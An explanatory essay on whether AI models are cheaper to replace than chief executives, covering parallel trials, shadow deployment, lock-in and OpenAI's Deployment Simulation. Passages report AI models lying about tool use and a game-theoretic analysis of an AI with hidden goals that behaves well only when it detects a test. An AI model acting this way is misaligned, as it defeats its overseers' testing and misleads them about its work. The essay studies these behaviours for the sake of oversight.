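# Can AI models be replaced more cheaply than chief executives? Parallel trials, shadow deployment and lock-in

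## Why chief executives are hard to replace, and why AI models might not be

Organisations that rely on an AI model must sometimes decide whether to replace it. Company boards face a similar decision about their chief executives, and they seldom dismiss one. A board cannot try out a successor in the job beforehand, and changing chief executives disrupts the company. An engineer, by contrast, can copy an AI model, run it beside a possible successor on the same work, and limit disruption by handing the work over gradually. Some people conclude that AI models will stay easy to replace, however much organisations depend on them.

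The incumbent is the model or executive now doing the work, and the candidate is its possible replacement. Replacement cost is everything an organisation loses or spends in switching from incumbent to candidate, apart from any difference in their quality. Entrenchment is protection from replacement for reasons other than being the best available choice. Economists who study boards use the word more narrowly, for the part of the cost of a firing that falls on directors personally rather than on shareholders.

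### How often boards fire

Between 10% and 13% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, appointed a new chief executive each year from 2016 to 2025, according to PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026). Celentano and Mello (2024) give a rate of about 10% for the broader S&P 1500. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* lists 30 changes of chief executive in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 36 a year earlier.

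Most of these departures are voluntary. Boards forced out about 2% of chief executives a year from 1970 to 2006, according to the finance professor Lucian Taylor in Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) finds about 3% a year in data that end in 2019.

It is hard to tell a firing from a retirement because companies need not give the real reason. *Family CEOs, Turnover, and Firm Performance* (Hamilton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual rules. A departure counts as forced if the Wall Street Journal reports it as forced. It generally also counts if the executive was under 60 and the newspaper mentioned no death, illness or new job, or if the company announced the retirement less than six months ahead. A 62-year-old whom the board quietly pushes out may therefore be recorded as retired.

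Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided the problem by ignoring stated reasons. They took the departure rate at the best-performing firms as the rate at which chief executives leave anyway, and attributed any excess at worse-performing firms to performance. By that measure, poor results cause 38% to 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies classed as forced. In a chief executive's second year, the chance of leaving over performance is 7.0%, compared with 4.6% for a forced exit. The 2% to 3% figure therefore understates how often companies and failing leaders part. The link between turnover and results can still be weak. In 2025, 14% of the worst-performing quarter of S&P 500 firms changed chief executive, compared with 12% of the rest, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies*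 (2025).

### From a firing rate to a cost

A low firing rate could mean that firing is expensive, that most chief executives do well, or that a replacement would do no better. To estimate the cost of firing, Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a mathematical model of the board's decision. In the model, the board cannot observe a chief executive's ability, so it starts with an estimate based on executives in general. It revises the estimate each year using the firm's profits relative to its industry and other signs, such as changes in market share or the state of unfinished projects. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the board fires the chief executive and hires someone of unknown ability.

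The threshold for firing a chief executive depends on what firing costs. If it cost nothing, a board would fire anyone who looked worse than an untried newcomer. The higher the cost, the worse the incumbent has to look before the board acts. Given how much ability varies between executives and how noisy profits are, each cost implies a particular firing rate, so an economist can estimate the cost from the observed rate. Taylor estimated that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million.

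Only part of that total is profit lost to severance, search fees and disruption. Most of it is what Taylor calls entrenchment, the personal burden on directors, such as the stress of the change or the loss of a business ally. Without entrenchment, all else equal, shareholder value would rise by 3%.

Entrenchment in this sense is whatever the model's other terms don't explain, so it includes the effect of any omitted factor that makes boards slow to fire. Dow (2013), in *Boards, CEO entrenchment, and the cost of capital*, describes one possible omission. A board that fires its chief executive reveals its own poor judgement, and investors then charge the firm more for capital. On this account, directors hold back even without any friendship for the chief executive, and part of what the model counts as entrenchment is a real cost to the firm. Taylor also cautions that shareholders may sensibly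 accept some entrenchment in advance, for example by appointing a friendly board, to attract a talented leader.

Press accounts of the same work give much larger numbers. Knowledge at Wharton reported that boards act as if firing a chief executive costs $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is real and $1 billion is entrenchment. That total is more than six times the earlier figure of $200 million, though the earlier figure was a minimum. Firm size probably accounts for the gap. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) restates Taylor's cost as 6% of a firm's assets, which is $200 million for a firm with $3.3 billion of assets and $1.3 billion for a firm with about $22 billion.

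If that is right, the billion-dollar figure is the least reliable, because it applies an average percentage to big companies. The same article reports that entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500. Taylor also found, according to Bloxham (2011) in *Should more CEOs be fired*, that the larger the company, the less its chief executive's performance seems to differ from that of peers, which may help explain the low entrenchment. When a board has little to gain from replacing its chief executive, that alone can explain why it rarely does so, without any hidden cost.

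Later estimates put the cost at a smaller share of assets. Remesal used the model, rather than press reports, to infer which departures were dismissals, and estimated a dismissal rate of 1.2% a year. Lyman, like Taylor, separated the real cost from entrenchment, and estimated the real cost from how profits moved around each change of chief executive.

| Estimate | Cost that boards act on | Part that shareholders bear |
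|---|---|---|
| Taylor | at least $200 million | the smaller part |
| Knowledge at Wharton, on Taylor's model | $1.3 billion | $300 million |
| Remesal | 3.4% of assets ($64 million at the median firm) | no separate figure |
| Lyman | 4.4% of assets (about $98 million at the median firm) | 0.7% of assets ($15.1 million) |

The dollar amounts vary too much to rely on, but entrenchment's share of the cost is steadier, at roughly three-quarters in the press version of Taylor's result and five-sixths in Lyman's.

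As a firm changes, its chief executive may no longer suit it, but the firm keeps them to avoid the cost of switching. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) estimates that cost at 20% of the median firm's annual earnings. It lowers the median firm's value by 4.8%, four times what a simpler estimate of the cost implies, because firms also lose value when they avoid replacing a poorly suited executive. Counting only the cost of replacements that took place would therefore miss most of the loss.

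### Four parts of the difficulty

These estimates combine several obstacles, and an AI model might avoid only some of them. The most familiar obstacle is uncertainty about the successor. Fortune (2026) reports that 84% of the chief executives appointed by S&P 1500 companies in 2025 had never run a whole company before. The board has to rely on interviews, references and past experience. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) represents the early evidence on a new leader in this way.

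Learning on the job is slow as well. In Lyman's model, the share of the board's initial uncertainty that remains after *t* years is

1 / (1 + *t* × (spread of ability ÷ yearly noise in profits)²)

Lyman estimates the spread of ability among chief executives at 2.1% of assets a year and the noise at 6.7%. At those values, about two-thirds of the uncertainty about a chief executive's ability remains after five years, and 40% after fifteen. This calculation assumes that ability stays fixed, which Jenter and Lewellen dispute. They find that boards respond only to the last three or four years of results, as if the fit between leader and company kept changing. If it does keep changing, a board never finishes learning about the incumbent.

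Boards are slow to learn how good a chief executive is, which also limits the benefit of making firing easier. In Taylor's model, removing entrenchment raises the share of chief executives fired each year from 2% to 13%, but profitability rises by only 0.5%. Bad leaders still do damage before the board recognises them, and more firings mean more severance.

Disruption at the handover is the part of the cost of replacing a chief executive that appears in the company's accounts. Much of the senior team may leave with the chief executive, and their successors need time to build relationships and settle on a strategy. Going by Lyman's figure of 0.7% of assets, this cost is modest compared with boards' reluctance to make the change.

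A departing chief executive also takes knowledge with them. Executives in Lyman's data had spent about nine years at the firm before taking the top job and then held it for another eight, and much of what they learned about customers, colleagues and past failures was never written down. Hamilton and colleagues find that chief executives from inside the firm tend to outperform outsiders, possibly because outsiders need time to learn first. They warn that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect, since insiders also tend to take over more profitable companies.

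Chief executives also influence the people who decide whether to replace them. The standard remedy is a board of independent directors, who have no close ties to the firm or its management, but this seems to do little. Lyman estimates that a more independent board lowers the effective cost of replacing the chief executive by about 15%, but the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. One likely reason is that chief executives help to choose directors, including those who count as independent. Celentano finds that rules setting a minimum number of independent directors also have only a modest effect. More pressure from shareholders doesn't always help either. Fisman et al., in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, find that shielding boards from shareholders can improve their firing decisions.

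### The trials that companies do run

Companies try out leaders to some extent, most often by employing them in other roles first. Spencer Stuart, an executive search company, found that 73% of new S&P 500 chief executives in 2025 were insiders, compared with 50% at the smaller companies of the S&P SmallCap 600. A large company can give a possible successor a division to run, with its own profit and loss, and see how they perform.

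Some boards turn succession into a contest. In the late 1990s three division heads at General Electric competed to succeed Jack Welch. When Jeffrey Immelt won in 2000, the company lost the other two within weeks: James McNerney left to run 3M and Robert Nardelli to run Home Depot. The board had years of evidence, but it was comparing people who ran different businesses (medical equipment, jet engines and power turbines) in different markets, and none of them had run the whole company.

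An interim chief executive holds the real job, so the board sees real decisions. But the previous leader has usually gone by then, and nobody else is making the same decisions under the same conditions. The period is also short, and by Lyman's formula even a full year of results removes only about 9% of the uncertainty about ability, and six months about 5%. Directors see more than profits and no doubt learn faster than that, but they still have only one person's record and nobody to compare them with. A proper parallel trial would need two people to run the same company through the same year.

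### The case that AI models are different

Something close to that is possible with AI models. A model's response depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and on its prompt, the text it receives with each request, including any standing instructions. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a user's own examples. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

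An organisation can test a candidate model before relying on it. In a shadow deployment, the candidate receives copies of real requests, but the organisation uses only the incumbent's answers. In an A/B test, the organisation sends randomly chosen users or requests to the candidate and compares the outcomes with the incumbent's. In a gradual rollout, it raises the candidate's share of live work in steps and checks the results at each step. If a check fails, the organisation rolls back to the incumbent.

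The optimistic argument then goes like this:

1. Because models can run as copies, an organisation can watch a candidate at work without first removing the incumbent.
2. Running the two side by side on the same requests shows where their answers differ, and an A/B test shows what the difference does to real outcomes. Both reduce uncertainty about the successor.
3. A gradual rollout confines early failures to a small share of the work, and a rollback undoes the change. This reduces disruption at the handover.
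4. The organisation keeps its prompts, documents and records, and a copy of the incumbent can stay available after the change. Little knowledge leaves with the incumbent.
5. A model does not pick directors or play golf with them, and the people who decide have test results in front of them. The incumbent has little influence over the decision.
6. Those four obstacles account for nearly all of what makes a leader costly to replace.
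7. So replacing an AI model will stay cheap, and an organisation will move whenever a clearly better candidate appears.

Premise 2 is the best supported, since testing models on the same requests removes much of the noise that leaves boards unsure about a chief executive for years. Premise 5 matters more than its place in the list suggests because, if chief executives are any guide, entrenchment is the largest part of the cost of replacement, and copying and testing don't directly reduce it. Dow's explanation of entrenchment also doesn't depend on social ties. A manager who staked a reputation on choosing the incumbent model has the same reason as a board to avoid admitting a mistake.

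Lock-in is an objection to premise 6 that applies even if trials are cheap. The prompts, fine-tuning, workflows and staff habits that an organisation builds around one model are worth less with any other, and they accumulate for as long as the organisation keeps that model. A cheap trial can then identify a better model while the cost of switching still locks the organisation into its current one.

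## What copying changes in the decision to replace

Copying helps more when more of what the incumbent relies on is stored in files. An AI model's weights, prompts, logs of past requests and stored memory (notes that some systems write during one task and read during another) are all files, so an organisation can duplicate them without disturbing the original. Two copies may still answer the same request differently, because most systems choose each word partly at random, but an engineer can repeat the request and measure how much the answers vary.

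Many organisations rent a model from its developer over the internet and never hold the weights. This hardly limits a trial, because the developer will run as many copies as the customer pays for. After the trial, however, the customer cannot keep a spare copy of the incumbent if the developer withdraws it.

Copying the incumbent's weights preserves whatever it learned through fine-tuning, but only produces a second incumbent. Engineers generally can't extract that learning from the weights and insert it into a differently built candidate. They have to train the candidate on the same examples, or on the incumbent's answers, and it may not learn the same things. So the claim that little knowledge is lost when the incumbent is replaced is sound for documents and logs, but doubtful for anything the model learned in training.

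Some things cannot be copied. An engineer can duplicate a database of orders, but not the supplier who has just received an order. A customer's trust in one assistant may not extend to its successor. The people who work with a model also pick up unwritten habits, such as double-checking certain of its answers.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company where this matters less. AI does all the work, so the company can copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, with tacit knowledge intact. Human firms can't clone their culture this way. Even the automated company couldn't copy its customers or markets, and Patel gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also expects a worse conflict of interest at the top, because the AIs running the company would know everything about it and the shareholders almost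 nothing.

### Many trials on the same cases

Unlike General Electric's board, an organisation choosing between AI models can compare them on identical work. It can give the incumbent and five candidates the same thousand requests overnight, while the incumbent carries on with its normal work.

Testing both models on the same requests makes the comparison much more precise. Some requests are hard for every model, so a model given a separate random batch might look worse only because its batch was harder. Suppose each model's scores vary from request to request with variance *s*², and the two models' scores on the same request have correlation *r*. The difference between their scores then has variance 2*s*² on separate requests but 2*s*²(1 − *r*) on shared ones. If *r* is 0.8, the organisation needs only a fifth as many requests per model for the same precision when the models share them.

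A trial of *n* cases resolves a share *n*/(*n* + *k*) of the organisation's uncertainty about the candidate, measured as variance. Here *k* is the noise variance in a single case divided by the variance of the candidate's true advantage. Lyman's formula for boards is the same, with years in place of cases and a *k* of about ten, so a board needs about ten years to resolve half of its uncertainty. Even if *k* were 100 for an AI model, 100 graded cases would resolve half of the uncertainty about it.

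The formula assumes that errors on different cases are unrelated. If the sample leaves out an important kind of work, or the graders share a bias, adding cases doesn't correct the error. Copying also doesn't speed up slow work. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives the example of tasks that take many months to complete and evaluate. A thousand copies can attempt such a task at once, but the organisation still waits months for the first result.

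### What a trial is worth

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty and replacement cost interact. Let *X* be the candidate's advantage over the incumbent, in money, over the whole time the organisation would use the candidate, and let *c* be the cost of replacing the incumbent. Assume *X* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Its mean is 0 because, before any trial, the organisation has no reason to think the candidate better or worse.

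Without a trial, the expected gain from replacing is −*c*, so the incumbent stays. A board considering an untried outsider is in a similar position, and Taylor put its *c* at $200 million or more.

A perfect trial reveals *X* before the decision. The organisation then replaces the incumbent only if *X* is greater than *c*, and otherwise loses nothing. On average that option is worth

E[max(0, *X* − *c*)] = σφ(*c*/σ) − *c*(1 − Φ(*c*/σ))

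where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The first term is the average advantage that the organisation collects from candidates it adopts. The second is the replacement cost multiplied by the chance of paying it. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the formula to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

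If σ = 10 and *c* = 5, the first term is 3.5 and the second is 5 × 0.31, or 1.5, so the option is worth about 2.0. A real trial leaves some uncertainty. If it resolves half the variance, the organisation's revised estimate of *X* has a standard deviation of 10 × √0.5, or about 7.1. Replacing σ with 7.1 lowers the option's value to about 1.0.

| Replacement cost *c* | Chance that a perfect trial leads to replacement | Value of a perfect trial | Value of a trial that resolves half the variance |
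|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 31% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 7% | 0.3 | 0.04 |

Better trials reduce uncertainty, while lock-in raises *c*, the cost of switching, so solving one problem does not solve the other. A perfect trial is worth less when switching costs 15 than a mediocre trial is when switching costs 5. With a perfect trial and a switching cost of 15, the candidate is better than the incumbent half the time, but the organisation replaces the incumbent only 7% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, it knows the candidate is better but rightly keeps the incumbent, because the improvement would not cover the cost of switching.

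At that cost, the organisation loses 3.7 on average compared with free replacement. Of this, 1.0 is money spent on switching and 2.7 is the benefit of better candidates that it passed over. Nickerson's estimates for chief executives show the same pattern.

The assumption that *X* averages zero may be too pessimistic for AI, because newer models are usually better. If the organisation expects the candidate to be better by *m*, it can use *c* − *m* instead of *c* in the formula. For example, an expected advantage of 10 lowers the effective replacement cost from 15 to 5. How often an organisation replaces its model therefore depends partly on whether models improve faster than its replacement cost grows.

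The results at high cost also depend heavily on the assumption that candidate quality follows a bell curve. At *c* = 15, all the value comes from the best 7% of candidates, so trials are worth more if outstanding candidates are more common than the curve implies. Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead when the true distribution isn't normal.

### Several candidates

Copying also lets an organisation test several candidates at once and take the best. With σ = 10, *c* = 5 and perfect trials, two candidates with unrelated advantages are worth 3.6 and five are worth 7.1, compared with 2.0 for one. Extra candidates help less when replacement is expensive. At *c* = 15, five candidates are worth only 1.4, less than one is worth at *c* = 5.

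Candidates' advantages are usually correlated, because developers train their models in similar ways on overlapping data, and the models tend to share flaws. If the five candidates' advantages have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, testing them all is worth 5.2 at *c* = 5. At a correlation of 0.8 it is worth 3.9, and if the five were identical it would be worth no more than testing one. Some correlation arises even without shared flaws, because the organisation compares every candidate with the same incumbent. If the incumbent is worse than the organisation thinks, all the candidates look better.

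Lee and colleagues derived an exact formula for two correlated alternatives and applied it to a Canadian trial of three inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease. A single inhaler looked best. The triple-inhaler treatment looked about $2,700 a patient worse, with a standard deviation of about $4,600, and the double-inhaler treatment looked worse still. Knowing for certain which treatment was best was still worth $1,019 a patient, because one of the alternatives might have been better. The amount by which an alternative is expected to fall short has the same effect in their formula as replacement cost has here.

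When trials are imperfect, the organisation must also discount the winner's score, because the top scorer among five candidates was probably lucky as well as good. It must decide whether to test a few candidates thoroughly or many briefly. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises work by Azevedo and colleagues on online experiments, which found that a firm should test many ideas with small samples when a few ideas are far better than the rest. An organisation that expects most candidates to be much like its incumbent, and one or two to be far better, would likewise test many candidates briefly.

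### What a trial costs

In a parallel trial the organisation pays for answers it doesn't use. Sending a candidate copies of a share *f* of all requests costs about *f* times what the candidate would charge for the full load, plus the cost of grading the answers. If candidates cost as much as the incumbent, copying every request to one of them doubles the model bill during the trial, and copying a tenth of requests to each of five raises it by half.

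Suppose a candidate would charge $100,000 a month for the full load. Copying a tenth of the requests to it for a month costs $10,000, and having experts compare 500 pairs of answers at $8 a pair adds $4,000, for a total of $14,000. With *k* at 100, the 500 graded pairs resolve five-sixths of the uncertainty. If each unit in the table stands for $10,000 and replacement costs $50,000, the trial is worth about $16,700, slightly more than it costs. If replacement costs $150,000, even a perfect trial is worth only $2,900.

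An organisation whose AI model is expensive to replace has reason not to run a trial of alternatives, so it may never learn that a better model exists.

Medical statisticians can plan a trial with the method in *Value of Information*, choosing the design and sample size that give the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of the data. In the example, the organisation could save money by copying only the requests it plans to grade. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* adds a shortcut. Perfect information is always worth at least as much as a real sample, so if perfect information isn't worth its cost, there is no need to calculate the value of an imperfect trial.

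### From copying to oversight

Some writers have concluded that, because AI can be copied, people could oversee it more easily than they oversee one another. Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument about emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains. Copies of a saved emulation would start with the same loyalties, so an owner could put some through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations to decide whether to trust the rest.

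Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a similar case for AI in "AI is easy to control". They argued that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI in simulated environments and reset its memory each time. The experiments are then perfectly reproducible and, unlike a human subject, the AI cannot adapt to the experimenter.

Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He accepts that today's language models don't change their weights as they work, but expects future AI to do so. Once such a system has done anything, even read the morning newspaper, it differs from the one researchers tested. Researchers could respond by letting copies learn in different settings and watching how they change. That would show how a candidate tends to develop, but not what it will learn in a particular year on the job.

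Pope and Belrose also stressed that researchers can inspect every weight in an AI, which they cannot do with a brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* counters that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them, and that research to close it is slow. The gap matters more when an organisation has to predict what a model will do in a situation that no trial included than when it is choosing between two models for routine work, where it can compare their answers.

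Carlsmith agrees with optimists that AI experiments are fast and cheap, and that researchers can vary one condition at a time. Carlsmith also thinks AIs may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in the most trusted positions. But researchers can't safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to do catastrophic harm, because the test would create the danger. They have to infer that behaviour from safer cases.

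In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose making repeatable experiments part of regulation. Developers would estimate a model's preferences from its choices in economic games with rewards at stake, retrain it if necessary and stress-test it before release. Outside bodies could then certify the results.

Cheap tests can also change how often people test. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses players who can pay to simulate one another to learn what the other will do. For example, if a supplier always sent honest robots, a customer deciding whether to trust them would stop paying for simulations, and the supplier could then profit by sending a dishonest one. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which the customer simulates only some of the time and the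 supplier sends a mixture of honest and dishonest robots. If misplaced trust costs the customer 100 and a simulation costs 2, then 2% of the robots are dishonest, because at that rate a simulation saves the customer, on average, exactly what it costs. Cheaper simulations lower that rate but don't bring it to zero.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse an AI that may secretly want something different from its owner. If it can tell tests from real work, it behaves well in the tests and does as it likes afterwards, so the tests are worthless. But the owner can run copies of it, or reset its memory, in tests that look exactly like the real job. The AI then can't tell whether it is being tested, so it has to behave the same way in both situations, or choose at random with the same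 odds in both.

Suppose such an AI gains 1 from doing the real job its own way and loses 1 from doing it the owner's way, and the owner uses it only if it behaves well in every test. If it always behaved well, it would get the job but lose 1 by behaving well there too. With one test, its best policy is to behave well a quarter of the time, so it passes a quarter of the time. With five tests, its best policy is to behave well 42% of the time, and it passes all five only 1.3% of the time. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen show that, given enough tests, the method still works if the AI gets partial clues about whether it is being tested. The tests still have to resemble real work closely, and copies of live requests do so better than questions an engineer has made up.

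## Shadow deployment: testing a successor on real work before it acts

In a shadow deployment, the candidate works on real requests, so nobody has to write a test. These requests include the typing errors, missing details and odd demands that test-writers leave out, and the candidate's mistakes do no harm. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a work on software engineering, explains that such trials are needed because tests run beforehand cannot fully predict how a model will behave in live use.

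### Running the trial

An engineer can send the candidate real requests in two ways. In live mirroring, the routing software copies requests as they arrive. *Shadow traffic for gateways (Preview)* (2026), from the cloud database company Snowflake, describes a product that copies a chosen percentage of requests to one or more shadow services. In a replay, the engineer runs old requests from the logs. A replay is easy to repeat with another candidate, but it doesn't show how the candidate performs under live load. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends live mirroring after a check on fixed prompts, because real traffic includes batch sizes and prompt lengths that the fixed prompts don't.

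The candidate needs everything the incumbent had when it answered, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it looked up. If an engineer replays a request from March with today's price list, the candidate may quote today's price and look wrong.

The engineer must also block the candidate's side effects. A written answer can go into a log, but if the job includes issuing refunds, the customer could be refunded twice. Engineers usually prevent this by recording the candidate's action without carrying it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement for automatic controllers, where the new controller logs what it would have done while the old one keeps running the system.

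Recording the candidate's proposed action without carrying it out is enough when the task ends with that action. In a longer task, the candidate needs the result of its first action to choose its second. If the incumbent did something else, that result doesn't exist, and the engineer can either end the trial there or invent a plausible result.

People or software then grade both models' answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and the engineer compares the grades request by request.

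Some useful results, such as speed and reliability, need no grading. Roblox, an online games platform, sent copies of live searches to a new search model for a week, according to *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026). Half the responses took less than 200 milliseconds, 99% took less than 400, and no request failed. Roblox measured these speeds with a cache running, which reuses stored answers to repeated searches. The company then ran an A/B test, since a shadow deployment can't show whether players would play more of the games that the new model found.

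Shadow deployment is most attractive where a bad answer could do serious harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses in medicine and clinical research, because staff can check the model's accuracy and its effect on their workflow before anyone acts on its output.

### Comparing the answers pair by pair

The advantage of testing both models on the same requests is easy to see when graders mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose the two models answer the same 1,000 requests:

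| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 780 | 40 | 820 |
| Incumbent wrong | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The candidate is right 85% of the time and the incumbent 82%. On 890 requests the models were both right or both wrong, and those requests favour neither. The evidence lies in the other 110, which split 70 to 40 for the candidate. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, divides the gap by the square root of the number of disagreements:

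(70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) = 2.9

Statisticians usually treat a result above about 2 as unlikely to be luck. If the organisation had instead given each model its own 1,000 requests and found the same 82% and 85%, the figure would have been 1.8, which is too low to rule out luck. The organisation would have needed about 2,500 requests per model for the same precision.

The reduction in test cases from pairing varies in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on a public benchmark and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend pairing as a general rule.

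The 40 requests that only the incumbent got right are called negative flips. They are worth examining separately because a candidate can be better on average and still fail at something that one group of users depends on.

Some disagreements come from randomness rather than a difference between the models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If two sets of the incumbent's answers differed on 60 of the 1,000 requests, much of the disagreement in the table would be noise. Messages from the same conversation are also not independent, so the analyst should treat the conversation as the unit. Otherwise the margin of error will be too small.

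### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, replays old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It introduced the method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the incumbent and cut each one off after a user's message.
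2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use automated graders to count how often each known kind occurs, and treat that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

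The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new ones. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after the second registration, so both sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, though only the first was made before the release.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three model changes, 13 rates of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%).

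That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models failed on any challenging prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the existing test 7 out of 10. When small changes are also included, the scores are 20 out of 27 and 16 out of 27.

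OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of exact rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, it published a forecast that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The researchers later measured 63 per 100,000.

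The researchers also set a harder test. They had registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates, and the data did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66, with support requiring a value below 0.05).

Many rates had barely moved, and in those cases the simulation mostly added its own errors. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, a developer can't know which group a category will belong to. The 92% figure has the same weakness, because it covers only the categories whose rates later turned out to have changed a lot.

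Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very good and others badly wrong. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

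In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Yet a replay would have exposed the behaviour when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, because Williams and colleagues found it by running their automated search on a simulated launch of that model. The method can therefore reveal a problem but be wrong by a factor of 20 about how common it is.

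### Where the errors came from

A replay can be inaccurate because the simulated environment differs from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched those in real use, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of the conversations, they also compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's.

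The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software than the live service uses. They have since corrected this.

An organisation can run the same check before relying on its own trial. It replays old requests through the incumbent and compares the new answers with the original ones. A large difference suggests a fault in the test setup, which would distort the candidate's results too.

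Shifts in the mix of conversations mattered less here, but the four models were closely related and had similar uses. Users might bring different requests to a much more capable model or one with new tools, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than between models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

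They also tested how well outsiders could forecast without OpenAI's logs, by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. A company choosing a model for its own use should be able to forecast more accurately than outsiders, since it can replay its own logs.

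### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is harder for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as file editors and web services. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change the systems they act on. OpenAI could not safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test might cause the damage it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second model generate the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulating model several aids:

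- the record of what happened the first time
- a copy of the code as it stood then
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

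That result shows that the simulation can fool one judge after eight rounds of tuning against it, but some simulated responses may still have been inaccurate. The record of the first attempt is also less useful the more the candidate's approach differs from the incumbent's, which is when accuracy matters most.

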